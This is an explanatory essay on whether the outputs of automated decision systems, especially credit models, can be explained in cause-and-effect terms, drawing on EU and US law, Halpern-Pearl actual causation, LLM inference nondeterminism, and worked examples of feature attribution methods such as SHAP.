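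She also separates causes from reasons. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. That description could be true without showing whether the answer was good. The same could hold for a complete causal account of a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units.

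Her objection is persuasive for goals that concern many people. A regulator can discover that the lender approves a smaller share of group Y than of group X, and measure how often the model is wrong, without explaining a single refusal. The objection is less persuasive for one person who was refused. P cannot learn from an approval rate that the lender has confused P's file with someone else's. A list of the data used might be enough to reveal that mistake, and Krishnan could fairly say that such a list is not an interpretation of the algorithm. But P would need to know more to challenge the rule itself. Krishnan herself says that her case for abandoning the concepts is not decisive.

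### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics demand a transparency from algorithms that human decision-makers, such as judges and loan officers, could never provide. When a loan officer refuses a loan, people accept an explanation based on the officer's beliefs and aims ("I thought the debts were too high") without asking for a description of the officer's brain. Zerilli and his colleagues think similar explanations should normally be enough for a machine.

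Psychologists have shown that even people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, and picked the best. 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, no one mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly all denied it.

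In another of their experiments, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and tended to think that these traits had made them dislike him. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. They instead give a plausible theory of why someone would react that way, often the same one an outsider would give.

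Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report their reasons accurately when the real cause is prominent and plausible, as unpaid debts might be for a loan officer. Their findings may also not carry over fully to lending, because choosing between identical stockings is unlike applying a bank's written criteria. But a loan officer put off by an applicant's accent might still sincerely cite the debts as the reason.

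One could conclude from this either that a machine's plausible explanation is no worse than what people already accept from each other, or that the human standard is too low to copy. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends something close to the first view. He notes that the methods for explaining deep networks (neural networks with many layers) put intelligibility ahead of completeness and even realism, and he considers this broadly the right approach.

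Lazar rejects the comparison with private mental states. An official can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had and who authorised her, and none of this requires insight into her motives. Institutions have long used written rules, records and appeals to guard against unreliable individuals. If that is the relevant human standard, it is fairly demanding, and an opaque model may fail it.

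The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) go further and defend a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their argument to automated transport, among other things. There are also practical reasons for a stricter standard. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants he or she handles, but a faulty model can repeat its fault in every branch of a bank. Engineers can also correct a model once reruns have exposed a fault, which is harder to do with a loan officer. Holding a model to a stricter standard is not obviously unfair if it can be explained more fully and more depends on its decisions. But these reasons support a stricter standard only for widely used systems with serious effects, and they do not show that a fuller explanation is always available.

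### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It did so after an automated credit assessment by a company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

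Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had infringed the GDPR by telling CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, still decided that the company had done enough, and CK challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court.

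The information the company had given CK also seemed to be untrue. The company told her that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should disclose other people's scores from the same calculation so that she could check this information. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the EU judgment, reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases.

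On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated mechanism works and the result it produced in their own case. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from this duty.

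The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, says more cautiously that this "could in particular be appropriate". For example, P's lender might write that P would have been approved with a northern address and everything else unchanged. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output.

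A trade secret does not remove the right to an explanation. A company that believes the explanation would reveal one must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges therefore found that the GDPR did not allow an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

The Vienna court had also asked whether people must be able to verify that the explanation is true. Advocate General Richard de la Tour thought so, and wanted the information to be complete enough for a person to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court of Justice did not repeat these words. It dealt with the accuracy of the underlying personal data under another part of Article 15, and told the company to explain any difference between the profile it had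 disclosed and the one it had used. A false explanation would clearly breach the duty, since it would not describe what the company "actually applied". But the judgment gives CK no way to detect one herself, other than comparing what she was told with what happened to her.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Two weeks after the CK ruling, the Austrian authority sent the trade body for financial service providers a circular drawing the industry's attention to the right of access in credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde (2025)).

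In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would turn the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision into a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Another would make it easier to refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which might affect someone who wants an explanation to prepare a lawsuit. The proposal did not rewrite Article 15(1)(h). The changes to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026 were separate and did not alter this part of the GDPR.

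### Article 86 of the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person makes real use of their own judgement. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for recruitment, education, credit assessment and the administration of justice, and the article excludes only those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

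That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For example, an applicant whose file a bank employee rejected after seeing a score could ask how much the score had counted. The duty to explain falls on the bank, not the company that built the model, even though that company may know much more about the model. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the ruling on CK, many fully automated credit decisions will come under the GDPR instead.

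Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but a later law has made its effect uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act and include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

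The text can support two readings. On the first, people have had the right since August 2026, because Annex III already lists the systems and the legislators could have delayed Article 86 but did not. On the second, the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk before the classification rules take effect. The second reading seems to fit the wording better, because those rules give the listed systems their high-risk status and exempt some of them. Until they take effect, it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers, and a bank that receives a request for an explanation has an arguable ground for refusing it.

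### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. Vredenburgh contrasts this duty, which covers every refusal, with US discrimination law, which requires an explanation only when there is evidence of discrimination. She attributes the difference to the stakes, which are higher in a single credit decision than in one employer's hiring decision.

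The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

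Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may find the principal reasons in more than one way. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| | Income | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 10 | 30 |
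| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 35 |
| Shortfall | 15 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 12 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 2 | 10 |

The main reason is income under the first comparison and time in the job under the second, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same. Neither answer is false, because the model used both factors. But the "principal reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and since the rule permits either method, it cannot require the lender to identify the one true cause.

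### State v. Loomis

Criminal defendants in Wisconsin have a weaker legal basis for demanding an explanation than American loan applicants. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges and was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of supervision. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, had rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret and he could not check whether the score was accurate.

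The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information behind the score for mistakes, because it came largely from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. He could not see how the tool weighted that information, but the court did not think he needed to. The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include warnings for the judge, among them that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised doubts about how the tool treats minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

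A judge who reads a warning knows to be careful, but not what to be careful about in the case before her. If COMPAS had given great weight to something irrelevant in Loomis's answers, neither he nor the judge could have found out from the report. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

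### Does any of these laws require proof?

The lender's letter to P, which mentions the arrears but not the address, shows how the standards differ. In the United States the letter would probably be unlawful, because the address was as decisive as the arrears and a lender may not omit a principal reason. Under the GDPR, the lender would have to tell P that it had used the address, since the Court of Justice requires that people can understand which of their data went into the decision. It is less certain whether the lender would have to say that a different address would have changed the result. The AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, which leaves similar room for argument. Under *Loomis*, P would not be told how the factors were weighted.

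None of these laws requires the decision-maker to prove that an explanation gives the true causes of an output. The GDPR and Regulation B come closest, because each requires a true account of what the decision-maker used. Both rely on someone complaining and on an authority or court inspecting the system afterwards. An inspector could read the lender's three-condition rule and see within a minute that the letter was incomplete. For a model of several billion numbers, the inspector would first need to know what makes a causal account of the output true.

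## What counts as a cause-effect explanation of an output?

"What caused this output?" can mean at least five different things. The table applies each meaning to applicant P, who has a steady income but also has arrears and an address outside the northern district. The fourth row assumes that the lender's rule came from training on old loans.

| What "the cause" can mean | In P's case |
|---|---|
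| The full trace of the computation | Every step the program performed, from reading the form to returning "refused" |
| The inputs whose change would alter the output | The arrears and the address |
| The internal parts that carry the effect | The counter that stood at one condition when the rule required two |
| The training data that made the model so | Old loans on which northern borrowers repaid more often |
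| The causes in the world of what the model predicts | Whatever makes people repay or default, such as keeping or losing a job |

All five answers can be correct at once, but they serve different people. The Court of Justice suggested giving people the second, by telling them how far different data would have changed their result. An engineer repairing the model needs the third or fourth. The fifth is Vredenburgh's causal explanation, which covers what generally helps borrowers repay.

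### When a model uses something that does not cause default

The second and fifth answers are the easiest to confuse. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) found that simple variables from the "digital footprint" customers leave by visiting or registering on a website, such as whether they use an Apple or an Android phone, predicted default about as well as credit bureau scores did. The type of phone is informative largely because it reflects things like income, and switching phones doesn't make anyone better able to repay. If a model refused someone a loan partly because they used an Android phone, saying that the phone counted against them would be a true account of the output, but it would not explain why anyone defaults.

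Advice based on the model alone can therefore raise applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay, as when applicants open dummy credit card accounts in an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, 2026). *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) adds that such behaviour weakens the statistical link the model relied on. A lender that retrains its model may then refuse people who followed its own advice. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes recommending only changes that improve the real outcome. That would protect lenders, and perhaps borrowers too, but it doesn't explain what caused the model's output. For example, advising P to pay off debts is sound, but it doesn't mention the address.

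Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to calculate each feature's share in a prediction depends on the purpose. Of the two methods they compared, one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. This makes sense, because a biologist wants to learn about cells and a refused applicant wants to learn about the model. Presenting one kind of explanation as the other is a mistake, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers have made it by reading such shares as causal effects.

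### Interventions

Many scientists and statisticians think of causes as things one could use to change their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so low readings predict storms. But moving the needle by hand does not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value:

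P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

In a causal model, Pearl's intervention on X deletes the equation that normally determines X, puts X = x in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The philosopher James Woodward instead sets out four conditions that an action I must meet to count as an intervention on X for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y:

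1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a placebo effect would in a drug trial.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by such a route.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged.

Critics call this account circular because it defines an intervention in causal terms. According to the encyclopedia, the account indeed cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. But a researcher can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, so an experiment can still be informative.

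Resubmitting P's form with a northern address easily meets all four conditions, because the tester changes only one entry. Moving P to a flat in the north would not, because a higher rent might also put P further into arrears. Finding out what affects a model's output is therefore much easier than finding out what makes people repay.

The interventionist account also allows absences to be causes, so a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death. A rival theory excludes such cases because it requires a cause to transfer something like energy or momentum to its effect. Lenders often refuse people for what they lack, such as a guarantor or a credit history, so the interventionist account is better suited to explaining refusals.

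### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test works for P. Changing either the arrears or the address reverses the refusal, so each is a cause.

The but-for test fails for applicant Q, who meets none of the conditions. If any one of Q's answers had been different, Q would have met one condition and the lender would still have refused, so the test implies that none of Q's features caused the refusal. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which there is more than enough to bring about the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to conclude that the votes did not cause the victory.

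Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause* in 2001 that deals with such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, a set of variables X with actual values x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: there are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
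- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

For P, X is the arrears and W is empty. P had arrears and the lender refused P (AC1), the lender would have approved P without the arrears (AC2), and X is a single variable, so it has no smaller part to consider (AC3). The arrears are therefore a cause of the refusal, and so is the address, by the same reasoning. P's steady income is not a cause, because the lender would still have refused P without it.

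For Q, no single feature meets AC2. Holding the other features at their actual values doesn't help, because all of them count against Q. But changing any two of income, arrears and address would reverse the refusal, and changing only one would not, so each of the three pairs is a cause. Halpern calls each feature in such a pair *part of a cause*, and remarks that this is often what people mean by "cause" in ordinary language.

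The earlier versions allow the variables in W to take values they did not have. If Q had had a steady income, the arrears would have been decisive, so the earlier versions count them as a cause by themselves. Halpern compares the versions using two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 50 would have killed the fish. The earlier versions count each company as a cause, while the modified one counts only the two together. Halpern knows of "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one", and recommends the modified version because it is simpler and handles many standard examples well.

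Chockler and Halpern also measure how close a feature came to being decisive. Its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that feature. In the 11–0 election, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would first have to switch sides. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) applies a version of this measure to a classifier, using only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

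| | But-for test | Original definition | Modified definition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: arrears | cause | cause | cause | 1 |
| P: address | cause | cause | cause | 1 |
| P: steady income | no | no | no | 0 |
| Q: no steady income | no | cause | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Q: arrears | no | cause | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Q: address | no | cause | part of a cause | 1/2 |

The numbers add up to 2 for P and 1.5 for Q, so they are not shares of the refusal, unlike the values from some feature attribution methods.

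Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that a true statement about actual causes may still be a poor guide to action. If the lender tells Q that arrears were among the causes, Q may pay them off, apply again and get another refusal. Q would then be in P's position, with one condition met, and the address would be decisive.

### The causes depend on the choice of variables

In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the only variables are the two throws and the breaking of the bottle, the definition cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern therefore adds variables for whose rock hit. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so the definition now counts only her throw as a cause.

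The same thing can happen with software. Suppose one version of the lender's program checks all three conditions and then compares the number of failures with two. A faster version checks income, then arrears, and checks the address only if the result is still open. For Q, it stops after two failures. Suppose we also add a variable for "the address check failed", which is false for Q because that check never ran. If that variable stays false and Q has no arrears, the program does not refuse Q. The arrears are then a cause by themselves, and so is the lack of a steady income, but the address is not part of any cause.

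The two programs give the same output for every possible applicant, so no test from the outside could tell them apart. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses only a classifier's inputs and output as variables, so its method would find the same causes of Q's refusal for both programs. Halpern considers it a feature that causes depend on the choice of variables, because including the mechanism in the description suggests that we care about it. But it also lets a lender choose between two defensible descriptions, one of which omits the address. A legal duty to state the true causes would have to specify the variables.

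Explaining an output also requires deciding whether the features affect each other. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, describe a bank's model that uses both expenses and cash flow. High expenses can cause negative cash flow, so an explanation that varies cash flow alone may miss the expenses that caused it. In a case study on US food assistance, ignoring such links more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious. That figure assumes the researchers' causal model of the applicants is correct. Under the same assumption, their algorithm provably finds every minimal cause, but with 30 variables it finished only two-thirds of cases within three minutes.

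In the experiments, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause, so there will often be no single answer to what caused an output.

### A complete trace always exists, but it is of little use

A program is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same output. Each step follows from earlier ones, so an operator can record and replay them all. In this sense, a complete and true causal account exists for every output of every deterministic model, however large. The lender's account of P's refusal would be short. P's steady income brought the count to one, the arrears and the address outside the north added nothing, and the lender refused because one is less than two.

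For a large model, the same guarantee is of almost no use to a person. A language model with seven billion numbers performs roughly two arithmetic operations with each of them for every word or part of a word it writes. Checking one operation per second would take about 440 years for a single word. The Court of Justice has held that a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right to an explanation.

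Even a shorter trace would list important and unimportant steps alike. To find out which steps mattered, someone has to change an input or an internal value and run the program again.

### The same input can give different outputs

Large language models, as companies usually run them, are not deterministic from the user's point of view. They write text in small pieces called tokens, and the operator often lets the model choose at random among the likelier ones. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes the model always choose the likeliest token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice the output often still varies.

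Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the text may then differ. If a bank assessed P with such a system, the number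 of other people using the server at that moment could be one cause of the result.

A complete trace still exists in this case, because the server would return the same results if it received the same batch again. But P's file is only part of the input, and the operator would need to have recorded the rest.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use the technique for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking, however, as *CoRun* (2026) achieved repeatable output with 15% to 324% more throughput than the lab's type of method.

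Variation also has sources other than batch size. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying factors such as whether the server split up a long prompt or reused earlier work. With one small model, three of four set-ups matched in every comparison, but with another, all four had mismatches in every category. The tests compared the raw scores for the next token, so a mismatch would not always change the text.

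Qin and colleagues then built a system with a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and the same starting state for any random choices always produce identical scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof covers one fixed model and configuration. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors can alter a model's answers, especially when it reasons at length before answering. Qin and colleagues also point out that a system could meet their definition and still compute the wrong scores every time.

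Causal claims are harder to test when a model's output varies between runs on the same input, because one rerun proves little. Suppose a language model refuses P in 90 of 100 runs with P's current address and in 40 of 100 with a northern one. The current address then raises the chance of refusal by about 50 percentage points. To find out whether it caused the refusal P actually received, the operator would have to replay that run with only the address changed.

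### What "guaranteed" could mean

A guarantee that an output can be explained in terms of cause and effect could cover any of five things:

1. Existence: there is a true causal account of the output.
2. Faithfulness: the explanation given names what really produced the output.
3. Completeness: the explanation leaves out no cause of the kind it claims to cover.
4. Stability: similar cases get similar explanations.
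5. Comprehensibility: the person who receives the explanation can understand it.

Any deterministic program satisfies existence. Mathematicians can try to prove the next three properties once the variables and the definition of cause are specified, but comprehensibility has to be tested on people. The lender's letter to P about the arrears is faithful and easy to understand, but incomplete.

Faithfulness can conflict with stability. P and Q differ only in income, and the lender refused both. A stable method might send them the same letter, but "you would have got the loan without your arrears" is true only of P. When a model treats similar cases differently, faithful explanations of those cases must differ too. Stability can also fail when every explanation is true. Any of the three pairs is a correct answer for Q, so software that picks one arbitrarily could give different reasons to two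 people with identical files.

Completeness conflicts most often with comprehensibility, though it need not. Suppose a lender required six of ten conditions and an applicant met none. Any six of the unmet conditions form a minimal cause, so the refusal has 210 minimal causes, and no one would read the list. "You needed six of these ten and met none" conveys the same information in one sentence because the rule is short. When a model has billions of learned numbers and nobody knows a short rule that matches it, an explanation of its outputs usually has to leave out some causes.

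## What do feature attributions and counterfactual explanations show?

When a model is too large for anyone to list the causes of an output, developers usually compute something shorter, such as a counterfactual explanation or a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Software can produce either without anyone understanding the model's internal numbers.

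### Saliency maps, LIME and Integrated Gradients

Suppose a credit model gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income up to €40,000, and no additional points for income above that. An applicant earns €60,000. How much did her income matter to her score?

The simplest method uses the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Her gradient for income is zero, because a little more or less income would leave her score at 40. For images, software computes a gradient for every pixel and displays the large ones as bright spots on a *saliency map*. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise.

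LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes random variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write the calculation as a search for the coefficients β that minimise

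E[(β · x′ − f(x′))²] + λ‖β‖²

Here f is the model, x′ is a random variation of the case, E is the average over those variations, and the last term keeps the coefficients small. LIME gives income a coefficient of zero if the variations stay within a few thousand euros of the applicant's real income, but a positive one if they range from €0 to €100,000.

Integrated Gradients, from 2017, compares the case with a *baseline*, a reference input such as an applicant with no income. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

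IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For this applicant, the gradient is 0.001 points per euro over the first two-thirds of the path and zero after that. Multiplying the average gradient by €60,000 gives 40 points, her whole score. So one method attributes zero points to income and another attributes 40. Both are right, because her income contributed 40 points but a small raise would add none.

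### SHAP for applicant P

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP in 2017. It uses the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline population. SHAP starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. It then averages over every possible order. In symbols, with p features and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known:

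φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j.

A lender approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions, which are a steady income, no arrears and an address in the north. Applicant P has a steady income but also has arrears and lives outside the north. As a baseline, suppose that each condition is met by half of applicants, independently of the others, so the expected approval rate is 1/2. Learning that P has a steady income raises the rate to 3/4, then learning of the arrears lowers it to 1/2, and learning the address lowers it to 0. How much each fact changes the rate depends on the order in which the facts are learned, and there are five other possible orders.

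| Order of revealing | Income | Arrears | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, arrears, address | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| income, address, arrears | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| arrears, income, address | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| arrears, address, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| address, income, arrears | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| address, arrears, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average | +1/6 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The averages add up to −1/2, which is P's result of 0 minus the baseline rate of 1/2. The arrears and the address get equal shares, which fits the finding that either one was decisive.

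The share for income is +1/6, but the lender would have refused P with or without a steady income. Applicant Q, who meets none of the conditions, gets −1/6 for each feature, though correcting only one of them would not get Q the loan. A nonzero SHAP value therefore doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the output.

The shares also depend on the baseline population. The table repeats the calculation with the two groups from the lender's city, where 30% of group Y and 80% of group X live in the north.

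| P compared with | Average approval | Income | Arrears | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | +0.17 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Group Y | 40% | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Group X | 65% | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.53 |

If P belongs to group Y and the lender compares P with that group, the arrears look like the main reason. If the lender compares P with group X instead, the address looks like the main reason. Every number in the table is a correct Shapley value.

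According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the formula is attractive because it is the only way of dividing the total that meets three conditions: players who always contribute the same get the same share, players who never contribute get nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. But these conditions apply only after someone has decided what the game is. An exact calculation also needs every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so for most kinds of model the software uses a sample of them.

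### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of methods and models, feature attributions can be no better than guessing at answering "what if" questions, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. People often read attributions as answers to such questions.

The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy two axioms. Φⱼ is the attribution of feature j for an input x, and X is a random input from the baseline.

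- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output, Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

SHAP meets both, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model's smoothness. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients do not.

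Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its actual value, with the other features fixed. The user must choose between two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output may rise with income under g₀ and fall under g₁. The user sees only the attributions and may use any rule to choose, including a random one. *Specificity* (Spec) is the worst-case probability that the rule chooses g₀, across all models that behave like g₀. *Sensitivity* (Sens) is the corresponding probability for g₁.

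The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that feature j varies continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes some values more than δ away. The second, the richness assumption, is that the class of possible models includes every function that behaves like g₀ or g₁ near x and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy it. Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every rule,

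Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. So does always answering g₁, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

In a model with one feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. If the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1 and the actual input is x = 0, the attribution is f(0) minus the average of f over that interval.

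| Model | Behaviour near x = 0 | Attribution at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | rises one for one | 0 |
| f(x) = −x | falls one for one | 0 |
| f(x) = 0 | flat | 0 |
| f(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5, then falls with slope 16 | flat | +1 |

The first three models behave differently around the input, some in opposite ways, but get the same attribution. The third and fourth behave identically there but get different attributions, because the fall far to the right lowers the fourth model's average output to −1, and completeness requires the attribution to account for the difference between that average and the model's output at the input.

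The general proof uses the same construction. The model has the desired behaviour within δ of the input and a straight piece further out, whose slope can be set to give the attribution any value. Linearity allows this to be done one feature at a time. One model can therefore behave like g₀ and another like g₁ while both have the same attributions. Any rule based on those attributions must choose g₁ with the same probability h for both models. So Spec is at most 1 − h and Sens is at most h, and their sum is at most 1.

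### Does the problem occur in practice?

A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary models have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined the average case for a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope of the output had opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models.

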